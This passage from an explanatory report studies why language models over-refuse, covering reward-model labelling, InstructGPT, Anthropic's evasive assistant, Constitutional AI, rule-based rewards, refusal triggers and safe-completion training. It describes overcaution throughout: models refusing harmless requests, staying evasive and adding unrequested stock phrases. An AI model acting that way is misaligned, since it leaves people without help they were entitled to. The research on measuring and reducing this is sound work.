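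The team reported that removing highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority judgement of harm for 18.6% of requests. They based these majorities on random groups of five annotators. In their detailed results, the majority changed for 17 requests when they used only the more consistent half of the annotators, and for 11 when they used only the less consistent half. It is unclear whether the 18.6% refers only to the comparison with the more consistent half or combines the two.

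The more consistent half also gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average. A company that kept only those annotators would probably end up with a more cautious model.

That would be an improvement only if the consistent annotators were right, and they may not be. The team measured inconsistency by how much a person's scores varied across requests on the same theme, compared with random groups of that person's scores. Someone who gives 100 to every request that mentions drugs, including a question about safe doses, would therefore look perfectly consistent, while someone who separates the dangerous requests from the harmless ones would look inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether filtering annotators this way produces better reward models.

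A safer test is to show annotators the same request twice, some time apart. This identifies those who answer carelessly, but an annotator with a firm misconception will still pass.

### Correcting the training loss

Engineers can use estimated error rates to correct what a model learns from overseers' stops. Suppose they are training an automatic monitor to predict whether an action is harmful. Training reduces a *loss*, a number that measures how wrong the monitor's prediction is. Let L_harm be the loss if the action was really harmful and L_safe the loss if it was harmless. Ordinary training uses L_harm whenever the overseer stopped the action and L_safe whenever the overseer let it pass. The corrected loss is

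- after a stop: [(1 − f)·L_harm − (1 − c)·L_safe] / (c − f)
- after a pass: [c·L_safe − f·L_harm] / (c − f).

On average, the overseer's errors cancel, leaving the loss that correct labels would have given. If an overseer stops a certain kind of action a share q of the time, the monitor learns to estimate that action's chance of harm as (q − f)/(c − f). This is the Rogan–Gladen correction again, applied to one kind of action instead of the whole log. Overseer C from the first example, who catches 90% of harm (c) and stops 30% of harmless actions (f), might stop a certain kind of lane change 36% of the time. Ordinary training would teach the monitor that these lane changes are harmful 36% of the time, but the corrected figure is (36 − 30)/(90 − 30), or 10%.

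A simpler option is to train on the most likely labels according to the Dawid–Skene method. Beskorovainyi did this with a small text classifier, using the original simulated annotators, who were equally accurate on both kinds of product. The classifier scored 1.2 to 1.8 points higher on a 100-point accuracy measure than when trained on majority votes.

Both options can do harm if the estimates are wrong. Walter and Irwig note that supposedly error-free results may still mislead if the assumed error rates are wrong. Suppose the engineers think an overseer stops 30% of harmless actions, but the true rate is 5%. If the overseer also stops 90% of harmful actions, they will stop an action with a 20% chance of harm about 22% of the time. The corrected estimate of the chance of harm is (22 − 30)/(90 − 30), which is below zero, so the monitor learns to treat a dangerous action as completely safe.

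Shared misconceptions cause the opposite problem. The three overseers who think a merge needs 40 metres stop 90% of the harmless 30-metre merges. With the model's estimates of 90% for c and 5% for f, the corrected chance of harm is 85/85, or 100%. The correction treats the 10% of merges that the overseers let through as misses, whereas without it the monitor would at least have learned from them.

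Using the overseers' true average false-positive rate of 13.9% doesn't help. The answer is still 100%, because the overseers make most of their false stops on one kind of merge. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) similarly warn that research data with 95% accurate labels can badly distort a result if the errors are related to what the researchers are studying.

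The engineers would need the false-positive rate for 30-metre merges specifically, which is 90%. The catch rate is also 90%, so these overseers are as likely to stop a harmless 30-metre merge as a harmful one. Their stops therefore contain no information about whether a 30-metre merge is harmful, and the engineers have to find out some other way.

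## How cautious labels taught language models to refuse

Some early chatbots refused harmless requests or gave evasive answers, and their developers later traced part of the problem to their own training data. The main experiments date from 2022 to 2024, and companies have since changed how they collect and use labels.

### From a ranking to a refusal

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, explain how OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, trained its InstructGPT models:

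1. Contractors write good answers to sample requests, and a language model learns to imitate them.
2. The model writes several answers to each of about 33,000 requests, and contractors rank them. A reward model learns to predict the rankings.
3. The language model answers more requests, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

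By the formula given earlier for stops and preference labels, with β set to 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores. A three-point lead means a 95% chance of being preferred. Nobody ranks the answers in the third step, so whatever the reward model learned from the contractors, including their excess caution, also affects requests they never saw.

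When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, one InstructGPT model replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that such hedging arose partly because they had instructed contractors to reward humility about what one knows. The contractors may then have favoured hedged answers, and the reward model learned to favour them too.

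### An assistant that stayed evasive

The AI company Anthropic had a more serious problem with caution. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collected two kinds of comparison. In one, crowdworkers asked for help and chose the more helpful of two replies. In the other, they tried to provoke the model into saying something harmful and chose the *more harmful* reply. Training then favoured the reply they had not chosen. The team let the workers decide what counted as harmful.

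Many early versions of the assistant gave the same exaggerated responses to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had trained too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. A reply like "I can't answer that" probably scores very well when a request is harmful. It is also much easier to learn than being helpful, because the model only has to recognise that the request is harmful.

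Later that year, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) reported in *Constitutional AI* that the earlier assistant had often refused to answer controversial questions. It could also keep giving evasive replies for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable request. They attributed this to crowdworkers rewarding evasive answers to harmful inputs.

In a footnote, they suggested that the instruction to pick the more harmful reply might also have been responsible. The reply a worker picked became the next turn, so the conversation kept getting worse. According to the first paper, the assistant never learned what a sophisticated reply to a harmful request looks like after the first turn. It learned only what not to do, though the team had hoped it would act like a hostage negotiator, who explains the objection and tries to talk the person out of the plan.

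This alternative fits particularly well with the evasiveness that lasted for the rest of a conversation, since the missing examples were of later turns. Both causes may have contributed, and neither requires the workers to have made a mistake. A worker asked which of two replies is more harmful would usually be wrong to pick "I can't answer that", even if that reply is useless, since the question is only about harm.

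The first team partly fixed the problem by adding more ordinary requests for help to the reinforcement learning. They also planned to have workers choose the best reply instead of the worst. This would need clear instructions, because workers in early trials sometimes found it confusing to provoke harmful behaviour while picking the least harmful reply.

### Choosing between two bad replies

An outside audit found that the workers often had no good reply to choose. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read about 4,200 of the 42,000 conversations that Anthropic's data treated as the more harmless of a pair. They sorted them into three groups:

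| Preferred reply | Share |
|---|---|
| Acceptable: refused for safety reasons, or explained the harm and gave advice | 11.8% |
| Unhelpful: nonsense, a repeated question or a failure to understand | 44.5% |
| Harmful, but less so than the alternative | 43.7% |

The auditors acknowledge that preferring a nonsensical reply to a toxic one is understandable, but a model trained on such choices may learn to fail on purpose. There is also the opposite risk that the model learns to give harmful replies, because training rewards them when the alternative is slightly worse.

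Some of the questions workers asked to provoke harm were harmless, such as what you would write with alphabet soup. If the preferred reply didn't answer such a question, the label could directly teach a model to refuse needlessly. The auditors sorted the replies themselves, and other readers might have drawn the line between "acceptable" and "unhelpful" differently.

### Replacing the workers with written principles

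*Constitutional AI* was Anthropic's attempt to train an assistant that was harmless without being evasive. The method uses no human labels for harm:

1. An assistant trained only to be helpful answers a harmful request, often badly.
2. It criticises its own answer according to a written principle, and then rewrites the answer.
3. A fresh model learns to imitate the rewritten answers.
4. That model writes pairs of answers to harmful requests, and another model chooses the better one according to a principle drawn at random from a list of 16.
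5. A reward model learns from these choices, together with human labels for helpfulness, and reinforcement learning proceeds as before.

The team found that the resulting assistant was "virtually never evasive". It usually responded to harmful requests by explaining its objections. Crowdworkers also preferred it to assistants trained on the earlier human labels for harm.

For these comparisons, however, the team had newly instructed workers to prefer a thoughtful reply to an evasive one when both were equally harmless. The older assistant had learned from labels collected without that instruction, so it was bound to do worse.

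The results don't show that AI labellers are less cautious than people, because the method also changed what the labellers were asked and what the model had seen. The rewritten answers in the third step gave the model examples of how to engage with a harmful request, which the human data had lacked. A human team with the same principles and examples might have done as well.

The AI labels also led to excesses. When the team trained for too long, the assistant became harsh towards users or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to harmful requests. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help. When the labelling model reasoned step by step, it gave its choice a probability of almost 100%, and the team got better results by limiting these probabilities to between 40% and 60%.

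### A model that refused every harmless request

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a different problem at OpenAI. The team had written policies for erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. Under these policies, the model was supposed to refuse some requests briefly, decline others with sympathy, and answer the rest, including some that only touched on a dangerous subject, such as a request to classify a hateful sentence.

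Annotators who had worked with similar policies for months collected four answers to each request and rated them from 1 to 7. These ratings made up about 1% of the reward model's data. The other 99% concerned helpfulness and contained no potentially unsafe requests.

The first language model trained this way refused every harmless request in the team's test. It also had a perfect safety score.

The team traced the failure to the mix of answers that annotators had rated. A refusal got the top rating when the request called for one, and should have got a low rating when the request was harmless. But only a third of the harmless requests had a refusal among their four answers, so the data contained about three times as many examples of good refusals as of bad ones.

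Suppose, to simplify, that a reward model can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, and is trained on comparisons in which refusals win three times for every loss. It will predict that people prefer a refusal 75% of the time, so it will score refusals ln 3, or about 1.1 points, higher on every request. OpenAI's reward model could partly distinguish the two kinds of request, but it still gave refusals of harmless requests almost the same score as helpful answers.

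A language model trained with those scores loses almost nothing by refusing. Suppose it loses 0.1 points for refusing a harmless request and 9.9 for answering a harmful one. By the same calculation as for a driver deciding whether to brake, it should refuse whenever the chance of harm is above 0.1/(0.1 + 9.9), or 1%. If it lost 3.3 points for a needless refusal, the threshold would be 25%.

The team repaired the data by replacing one less-than-ideal answer to each harmless request with a refusal from a list of about 50. A model trained on the repaired data no longer refused everything.

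### Wrong labels and missing examples

This failure could have occurred even if every rating was correct. An audit that compared each rating with a reference label could have found no false positives, and extra annotators would only have confirmed the ratings. The robot-learning method HG-DAgger leaves a similar gap when it records a driver's takeovers but not the merges the driver let continue.

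To find such a gap, engineers could count how many harmless requests in the data come with a low-rated refusal. They could also give the reward model pairs of answers to harmless requests, one helpful and one a refusal, and check that the helpful one scores clearly higher. This takes far less time than training a language model and finding the gap afterwards.

Other cautious behaviour came from annotators' judgements. In one of OpenAI's experiments, some annotators ranking replies about self-harm favoured those that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users elsewhere. The annotators presumably meant well and didn't think about where the user might be. Correcting this requires changing the instructions and either relabelling the replies or collecting new ones, rather than adding more refusals to the data.

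InstructGPT's problems seem to have come from both its labeling instructions and a gap in its training data. Ouyang and colleagues attributed its hedging to what they had told contractors to reward. The model also went along with false premises, as when a user asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, and they attributed this to having too few such requests in the training data.

The two causes can be hard to separate. OpenAI's repaired model still refused about 15% of harmless requests in a human evaluation. Some of these refusals may reflect annotators' judgement about which requests were dangerous. Annotators agreed with only 85% of the requests that an automatic labeller marked as ones the model should answer, and either the annotators or the labeller could have been right about the rest. The repair may also have left some of the imbalance in place.

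### Writing the rules down

Mu and colleagues' own method replaced the human safety ratings with explicit rules. They broke their policies into simple statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology", "judges the user" or "provides a complete and accurate response". A language model acting as *grader* estimates the probability that each statement is true. The total reward is

R + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N,

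where R is the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness, φᵢ is the grader's probability for statement i, and wᵢ is the weight of that statement.

To set the weights, the team had a model write four answers to each request, ranging from ideal to unacceptable, and adjusted the weights until the total reward ranked them correctly. People labelled only 518 answers, which the team used to improve the grader's instructions. If the language model refuses a harmless request during training, the rules lower its reward, even if nobody had included that refusal in a dataset.

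Researchers on the team then compared three models without knowing which was which. They used real user requests that a filter had flagged as unsafe, along with 198 harmless requests from XSTest, a public test of over-refusal. The last column comes from a separate automated test on 790 flagged requests from real users.

| Safety training | Safe answers | Harmless requests not refused | Safe answers to flagged requests |
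|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 98.1% | 69.3% |
| Human labels, after repair | 100% | 84.7% | 99.8% |
| Explicit rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 96.0% |

The rules avoided about four fifths of the needless refusals that human labels produced, but they let through some unsafe answers. The first column probably overstates the models' safety, because it seems to include their answers to harmless requests, which made up most of the set. The last column better shows how they handled dangerous requests. It relied on the same kind of grader as the training did, but two other safety classifiers ranked the models in the same order.

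The study's summary score, F1, gives equal weight to safety and to not refusing. The model with no safety training scores higher (95.8) than the one trained on human labels (91.7), which is strange if you think harmful answers are much worse than refusals.

The human-label model refused only 4.5% of the XSTest requests in an automated check, so most of its needless refusals in the human evaluation probably came from real users' flagged requests, which the researchers had judged harmless. A developer who relied on XSTest alone would have seen less than a third of the problem.

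The rules could also counteract a reward model that was already too cautious. In a smaller language model, adding them to the reward model trained on human safety labels cut needless refusals by 16 percentage points.

### What automated graders get wrong

A grader that replaces annotators still depends on human judgement, because it applies rules that people wrote. It will enforce a rule even if the rule is overcautious, and it also makes its own mistakes. Mu and colleagues trained the same language model separately with graders of four sizes. Safety stayed about the same, but the model over-refused more when the grader was smaller.

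The team also measured how often the total reward ranked a flawed answer above the ideal one.

| Grader | Errors on requests to answer | Errors on requests to refuse briefly |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 32.7% | 5.2% |
| Small | 17.3% | 0.9% |
| Medium | 5.4% | 0.6% |
| Large | 1.5% | 0.3% |

The smaller graders' errors were systematic and fell mostly on harmless requests. With the small grader, the reward was about 20 times as likely to be wrong on a request the model should answer as on one it should refuse. A language model trained on such rewards gets much more reliable feedback about when to refuse than about when to answer.

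One likely reason is that good help is harder to recognise than harmful content. The small grader was right 93% of the time about whether an answer contained disallowed material, but only 62% of the time about whether it was complete and accurate. Even the large grader was right only 83% of the time on the second task. Anthropic's first team had noticed a similar difference in the learner, which learned to refuse more easily than it learned to help.

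The large grader was about the size of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and today's best models would probably make fewer of these errors. The result still matters to developers who choose a small grader to save money. They would miss the problem if they tested only for safety, because safety hardly changed with the grader's size.

Language models used as graders may also rate refusals higher than users do. *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) compared how language models and human users rated different kinds of refusal. The models rated refusals on ethical grounds, such as "I can't help with that because it may be harmful", significantly more favourably than people did, but there was no such difference for refusals on technical grounds, such as lacking up-to-date information. If developers train a new model on model ratings like these, it could refuse more readily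 than its users want, even if no human annotator was overcautious.

The same kind of bias can affect measurements of over-refusal. *PowerBench* (2026), a test of how language models respond to requests that would shift power between people, used one AI judge to decide which answers were refusals and checked its decisions against another's. The two disagreed on only 151 of 2,880 answers, but in 133 of those cases the main judge labeled the answer a refusal and the other did not. Random disagreements would mostly have cancelled out, but because these leaned one way, the choice of judge changed the measured refusal rate by about four percentage points.

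### How practice changed

Lambert (2026) recalls in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that several prominent models released in 2023 refused innocent questions because of single words such as "kill". He blames developers' guidelines for collecting data, which set the balance between safety and usefulness, rather than the training method itself. The hidden instructions given to a finished chatbot also affected how often it refused, and many chat services run separate filters that can block a request before it reaches the model.

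Such refusals have since become less prominent. According to Lambert, the industry now focuses on a narrower set of harms, and developers have tests that measure over-refusal directly. Over-refusal still happens, though. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) tested language models on criminal-court work, where translating a description of a violent crime is an ordinary task. The models refused 6.4% of translations and 7.2% of summaries. Three AI judges agreed almost perfectly on which outputs were refusals.

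Lambert describes changing the training data as the accepted remedy. This is often easier to do with a *base model*, which has learned to predict text but has not been trained on human preferences. Many companies instead adapt a finished chatbot, which has had that training, and habits such as over-refusal can be much harder to remove from it.

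## What sets off unnecessary refusals and what reduces them

Developers can correct an overcautious model more precisely if they know what in a request sets off its refusals. For example, killing a Python process means stopping a computer program, which is harmless. A model that refuses to explain how to do it may have learned that requests containing "kill" usually end in a refusal.

Models can learn to over-refuse even when every training label is correct. The behavior of OpenAI's model that refused every harmless request suggested this, and experiments from 2026 support it. The experiments also test changes to the examples a model sees and to how it learns from them.

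### Requests that only sound dangerous

Paul Röttger and colleagues published XSTest, an early test for unnecessary refusals, in 2023. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* describes it as 450 requests that pair harmless questions that sound dangerous with similar unsafe ones.

The test needs both harmless and unsafe requests, because a model could get full marks on the unsafe ones by refusing everything, or on the harmless ones by refusing nothing. To do well on both, a model has to respond to the harm in a request. If it reacts to the word "kill" instead, it will treat a question about killing a computer process the same way as one about killing a person.

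The lab now marks XSTest as saturated, meaning models score too high for the test to distinguish between them. But a model that scores well can still over-refuse elsewhere, as OpenAI's model trained on human safety labels did.

Newer tests are larger. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* contains about 80,000 requests, most of them harmless but on sensitive subjects. A language model wrote the harmless requests and other models checked them, so some of the "harmless" labels may be wrong.

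### Harmless phrases inside harmful examples

Safety training often consists of *fine-tuning*, or further training, an existing model on harmful requests paired with refusals. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue that the harmless parts of those requests cause over-refusal. One example is a request for help creating a fake testimonial video, with actors posing as genuine users of a product. The deception is harmful, but asking for help, creating a video and endorsing a product are not. Because the refusal follows the whole request, the model learns to associate refusing with the harmless parts too, which Xue and colleagues call *refusal triggers*.

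To extract them, the team had OpenAI's GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each request and keep everything else. For example, a request for steps to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents became one for steps to get documents out of a filing cabinet legally and securely. If GPT-4o wouldn't answer the cleaned-up request, the team repeated the extraction.

GPT-4o also rewrote each trigger in three ways, each less similar to the original than the last. The team then fine-tuned an "uncensored" variant of Meta's Llama 3, which had rarely refused before, and measured how often it refused each version of the triggers.

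| Harmless request | Before safety training | Trained only on refusals | Trained on refusals and helpful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted trigger | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Reworded, same objects and actions | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| One object or action may be missing | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Any of them may be missing | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

The column for training only on refusals is not very informative, because a model trained that way will refuse almost anything. The last column is more useful. Helpful answers to harmless requests had four times the weight of refusals in that case, and the model still refused 71% of the triggers. It refused less often when the requests were further from the harmful originals, as the trigger account predicts.

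But the model also refused 45% of the loosest versions, which means much of the over-refusal was not due to the triggers themselves. In another experiment, a model trained on refusals and about 22,000 ordinary instructions refused 96% of a set of school maths problems. These problems have little in common with burglary or fraud, so refusing seems to have become the model's default.

If triggers cause over-refusal, teaching the model to answer them should reduce it. The team made 248 harmless training examples from the triggers, paired each with a helpful answer, and used these examples in place of the ordinary instructions.

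| Requests refused or not refused | Before safety training | With 22,000 ordinary instructions | With 248 trigger examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests refused | 5% | 57% | 21% |
| School maths problems refused | 0% | 96% | 1% |
| Hard OR-Bench requests refused | 17% | 100% | 59% |
| Harmful requests *not* refused | 86% | 1% | 8% |

The trigger examples greatly reduced needless refusals, but the model failed to refuse 8% of harmful requests instead of 1%. In most of Xue and colleagues' results, refusals remained above the level before safety training, although they write that their method brought refusals below it. They detected refusals by looking for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", so they would have missed evasive answers worded differently.

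When the team built the harmless examples from looser rewrites of the triggers, the model refused 55–60% of everyday requests instead of 21%, and failed to refuse 3–4% of harmful ones instead of 8%. Harmless examples therefore seem to reduce unnecessary refusals most when they closely resemble the harmful ones, but that resemblance also makes the model slightly less likely to refuse harmful requests.

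The requests in the safety dataset were harmful and refusing them was right, but the dataset lacked examples showing where refusals should stop.

### Refusals that spread to ordinary requests

Training can make a model more likely to refuse. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three open models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful requests paired with safe refusals. The two larger models then responded safely to more than 90% of harmful requests, and the smallest to about 75%, but all three also refused more than 20% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous.

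For the smallest model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B, the team also tracked the *refusal probability*, the total probability the model assigned to a list of stock refusals such as "I cannot" and "I apologize". For the request "Describe what happens when a hurricane forms", this would ideally have stayed close to zero, but it reached about 10% in the early and middle stages of training.

The 10% figure comes from a single request to describe a hurricane, although refusal probability also rose sharply across 300 ordinary requests. The figure may be slightly too high because some phrases on the list begin with other listed phrases, so adding their probabilities counts some answers twice. In the team's tests, the models always chose the most likely next word, so a 10% refusal probability would normally produce no refusals. If the model picked words at random according to their probabilities, it would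 refuse the hurricane request about one time in ten.

Lu and colleagues explain this by how training on one request changes the answers to others. Let x be a harmful request in the training data and x′ some other request. K(x′, x) measures how strongly the changes that training makes for x also affect the model's output for x′. After a small training step, roughly,

change in the probability of refusing x′ ∝ K(x′, x).

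If K were zero, learning to refuse a question about killing a person would have no effect on how the model answers a question about killing a Python process. The team estimated K using 25 harmful requests, 25 harmless lookalikes and 25 ordinary requests. K between harmful requests and lookalikes was high from the start and hardly changed during training, so learning to refuse the harmful requests kept carrying over to the lookalikes.

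### Separating lookalikes before safety training

If this similarity causes over-refusal, reducing it in advance should lead the model to refuse fewer of the lookalikes. Lu and colleagues tested this with *contrastive refinement*. A language model processes text in layers, each of which represents the text as a long list of numbers. Before safety training, the team used 250 harmless XSTest requests and 500 harmful requests to train the model to make its middle-layer representations similar within each group and different between the groups. They then fine-tuned it on the same instructions and refusals as before.

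For comparison, they trained models without the contrastive stage but with the XSTest requests added to the safety training. The table shows how many OR-Bench requests each model answered and how often it responded safely to harmful requests.

| Model | Standard safety training | Lookalikes added to safety training | Contrastive stage first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72% answered, 72% safe | 69% answered, 77% safe | 83% answered, 81% safe |
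| Qwen2.5-7B | 34% answered, 95% safe | 53% answered, 95% safe | 71% answered, 94% safe |
| Llama-3-8B | 59% answered, 93% safe | 59% answered, 91% safe | 85% answered, 91% safe |

The contrastive stage did better than adding the same harmless requests to the safety data, which supports the idea that similarity matters. It also lowered K between harmful requests and lookalikes, as intended. OR-Bench is a fairer test here than XSTest, because the model had already seen XSTest's harmless requests in training.

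Safety fell by one or two percentage points in the larger models and rose in the smallest. Llama's accuracy also fell, from 56% to 51% on a set of difficult science questions and from 45% to 39% on another set. An AI judge preferred its answers to those of the standard model only 46% of the time.

Adding the 250 XSTest lookalikes had a weak effect, while Xue and colleagues succeeded with only 248 harmless examples. The source of the examples may explain the difference. Xue and colleagues made theirs from the same harmful requests that taught the model to refuse, whereas the XSTest requests were written independently. The XSTest requests were also a tiny share of a dataset with more than 20,000 examples.

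### When harmful examples all push the same way

A model may keep refusing harmless requests even if its safety training includes those requests with correct, helpful answers. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, October 2026) proposes an explanation.

They first plotted how Llama-2-7B-Chat, an older Meta model, represented requests at each layer. Harmful requests and harmless lookalikes formed separate groups at layer 13, but the groups increasingly overlapped in later layers. The model may therefore distinguish the two kinds of request, then lose some of that distinction before it writes an answer. But the plots reduce thousands of numbers to two dimensions, so groups that overlap in the plots may still be separable inside the model.

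They then studied *gradients*, which show how each training example would change the model's parameters. Harmful requests had similar gradients, so their effects added up along a few directions. Harmless requests that resembled them had gradients that pointed in more varied directions.

The team measured a model's preference for refusing a lookalike as

m = log(probability of a refusal) − log(probability of the helpful answer).

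Let h be the average gradient of the harmful examples, r the gradient that would teach the model to refuse the lookalike, and a the gradient that would teach it to answer. A training step of size η on the harmful examples changes m by approximately

η(r·h − a·h),

where the dot products measure how far two gradients point the same way. If r·h is larger than a·h, learning to refuse harmful requests also makes the model more inclined to refuse the lookalike. In the team's measurements, the harmful gradients were indeed more similar to r than to a.

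Small effects can accumulate. Suppose r·h is 0.5, a·h is 0.2 and η is 0.01. Each step then raises m by 0.003. If nothing counteracted this, 1,000 steps would raise m by 3 and multiply the ratio of a refusal's probability to the helpful answer's by about 20.

Chen and colleagues' remedy, GOAL, removes the part of each lookalike's gradient that lies along the main directions of the harmful gradients. It also trains the model to keep lookalikes and harmful requests apart in its final layer. Compared with the next-best methods, it reduced over-refusal by up to 14.03% more in relative terms and improved safety by up to 1.20%.

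The main results show no loss of safety, but they are a fairly indirect test of the explanation because the gain comes from two changes made together. GOAL also leaves the harmful gradients as they are, so the pull towards refusal that the theory describes remains. The team considered giving harmful gradients less weight, but warned that this could make the model worse at refusing requests it should refuse.

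### Reasons without stock refusals

Harmful examples may resemble each other partly because of their answers. Refusals in safety datasets often open with a stock sentence such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", whatever the request. A model can learn to produce that sentence without learning what was wrong with the request.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested this by keeping the requests the same and changing the answers. They fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests. A larger language model rewrote the answers to the harmful requests in several ways:

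- **Stock refusal and reasons.** The answer apologises and declines, then explains why the request is harmful.
- **Stock refusal only.** The answer declines without an explanation.
- **Reasons only.** The answer explains the harm but never announces a refusal.

They also tried reasons that named the requested act, such as counterfeiting money, instead of using vague phrases like "this kind of behavior". The table shows how two models responded to XSTest's harmless requests and to a separate set of harmful ones.

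| Answers in the safety data | Harmless answered, Llama | Harmless answered, Mistral | Harmful answered, Llama | Harmful answered, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal and reasons | 39% | 49% | 2% | 0% |
| Stock refusal only | 48% | 56% | 2% | 1% |
| Reasons only | 71% | 75% | 6% | 6% |
| Reasons that name the act | 80% | 83% | 5% | 8% |

The Llama model trained on stock refusals with reasons refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. When trained only on reasons, the model gave cheerful instructions, and it still responded to a question about blowing up a house by explaining the danger.

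This is unusually clear evidence about a cause, because every version used the same requests and refusing them was always correct. Explanations didn't help if a stock refusal came first. A model writes its answer in order, so once it has written "I'm sorry" it will usually go on to refuse, and the reasons come too late to change that. When Kim and Kim moved the stock sentence from the start of the answer to the middle, Llama answered 58% of the harmless requests instead of 39%.

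Stock refusals might also explain why Chen and colleagues found such similar gradients among harmful examples, since training on responses with the same opening words probably changes the model in similar ways. Researchers could check this by comparing the gradients of models trained with and without the stock sentences.

The remedy made Llama slightly less safe. When trained on reasons only, it answered 32 more of every 100 harmless XSTest requests, but also four more of every 100 harmful ones. If answering a harmful request is 99 times as bad as refusing a harmless one, the remedy is worthwhile only when harmful requests make up less than about 7.5% of all requests that sound dangerous. On tests that use tricks to get around a model's safety training, models trained on reasons only were about as safe as those trained on stock refusals with reasons.

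Stock sentences can't be the whole explanation, since Llama still failed to answer 29% of the harmless requests without them. Kim and Kim counted partial refusals and overly cautious answers as failures, along with outright refusals.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

A user who asks how much current it takes to light a firework may be planning a display or building a bomb. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* explains that the company's earlier models learned to judge such a request and then either answer it fully or refuse. For GPT-5, which it released in August 2025, OpenAI switched to *safe-completion* training, which scores the answer in two ways:

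- An answer that breaks the safety policy gets a penalty, which is larger for more serious violations.
- A safe answer gets a reward for helpfulness. It can earn this by doing what the user asked, or by explaining what the model can't provide and offering a safe alternative.

Under this system, a bare "I can't help with that" is safe but earns little for helpfulness, so the model can earn more by saying something useful. OpenAI's earlier rule-based rewards for GPT-4 also scored answers, but their policies first sorted requests into those to answer and those to refuse.

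The remedy is based on the assumption that models over-refuse partly because they are forced to make an all-or-nothing decision about each request. OpenAI compared GPT-5 with o3, an earlier model with refusal training, and found GPT-5 both safer and more helpful. This comparison alone doesn't show that the training method was responsible, since newer models tend to be better in many ways. But OpenAI also reported better safety and much greater helpfulness in controlled internal experiments. Safety improved most for *dual-use* requests, which could serve harmless or harmful purposes.

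OpenAI's main comparison measured average helpfulness among safe answers. Needless refusals lower that average, but vague or incomplete answers do too, so the result is only indirect evidence about over-refusal.

OpenAI reported no loss of safety, and the unsafe answers that remained were less severe. However, some legitimate users get less help. In OpenAI's example, a user asked for the battery, wiring and current needed to ignite a small pyrotechnic charge. The older o3 gave detailed figures, while GPT-5 declined to, pointed the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered to draft a checklist. A professional with a permit for the display would have got more from o3.

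Safe-completion training mostly replaces full answers and flat refusals with partial help, so it doesn't always make a model less cautious. If the safety policy is too strict, the model will learn to leave out harmless details, and a test that counts only refusals may not detect the omissions.

### Consistent caution and brittleness

A model can be overcautious without being brittle. A model that refuses every question about knives, including how to sharpen one, is too cautious but consistent. A model that explains how to *stop* a Python process but refuses to explain how to *kill* one is brittle, because its answer changes with the wording even though the harm is the same. A brittle model may also be too permissive, if rewording a harmful request is enough to get an answer.

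Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that refusal training can make models brittle when a user's intent is unclear. For example, a model might refuse whenever it estimates the chance of harm at 10% or more. If one user's wording of a question leads to an estimate of 9% and another's leads to 11%, the first user gets a full answer and the second gets nothing. A model that gradually leaves out detail as the risk rises would treat the two users almost the same.

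Refusal rates alone can't confirm this. Suppose testers word each harmless request in two ways, and the model refuses a share r of all the versions. The share of pairs in which it refuses one version and answers the other can be at most 2r, or 2(1 − r) if r is above one half.

| Refusal rate on harmless requests | Largest possible share of pairs treated differently |
|---|---|
| 3% | 6% |
| 50% | 100% |
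| 91% | 18% |

A model that refuses 91% of harmless requests is extremely overcautious but can't be very inconsistent. A model that refuses 50% could treat two wordings of the same harmless request alike in every case or in none. XSTest's pairs can't show how consistent a model is across wordings, because the two requests in each pair differ in harm as well as wording.

When Xue and colleagues reworded the triggers but kept the same objects and actions, the refusal rate barely moved, from 71.4% to 70.6%. This looks more like consistent caution about certain subjects than like brittleness. But the averages could hide changes in both directions. With those rates, the model could have refused one version and answered the other in up to 58% of the pairs.

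*Saying “for AI safety research” made models refuse more* (2025) tested four models from Anthropic and Google on rewriting harmful requests as safe paraphrases. Adding the phrase "for AI safety research" made some of them refuse more often. This looks like brittleness, since the stated purpose doesn't make a safe paraphrase any more dangerous. The test used only 100 items, and newer models have replaced all four.

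*When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (Xiao, 2026) found that warning language can make AI agents that use software tools hold back when nothing in the task warrants it. The effect of wording varied between models and did not appear consistently in a second setting.

There is strong evidence, at least for small open models, that safety training makes models refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The evidence that it makes them brittle is weaker, because few of these experiments compared answers to differently worded versions of the same request. The resemblance may also lie in a request's subject rather than its particular words, in which case a model could consistently refuse harmless requests about that subject, however they are worded.

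### How much current models over-refuse

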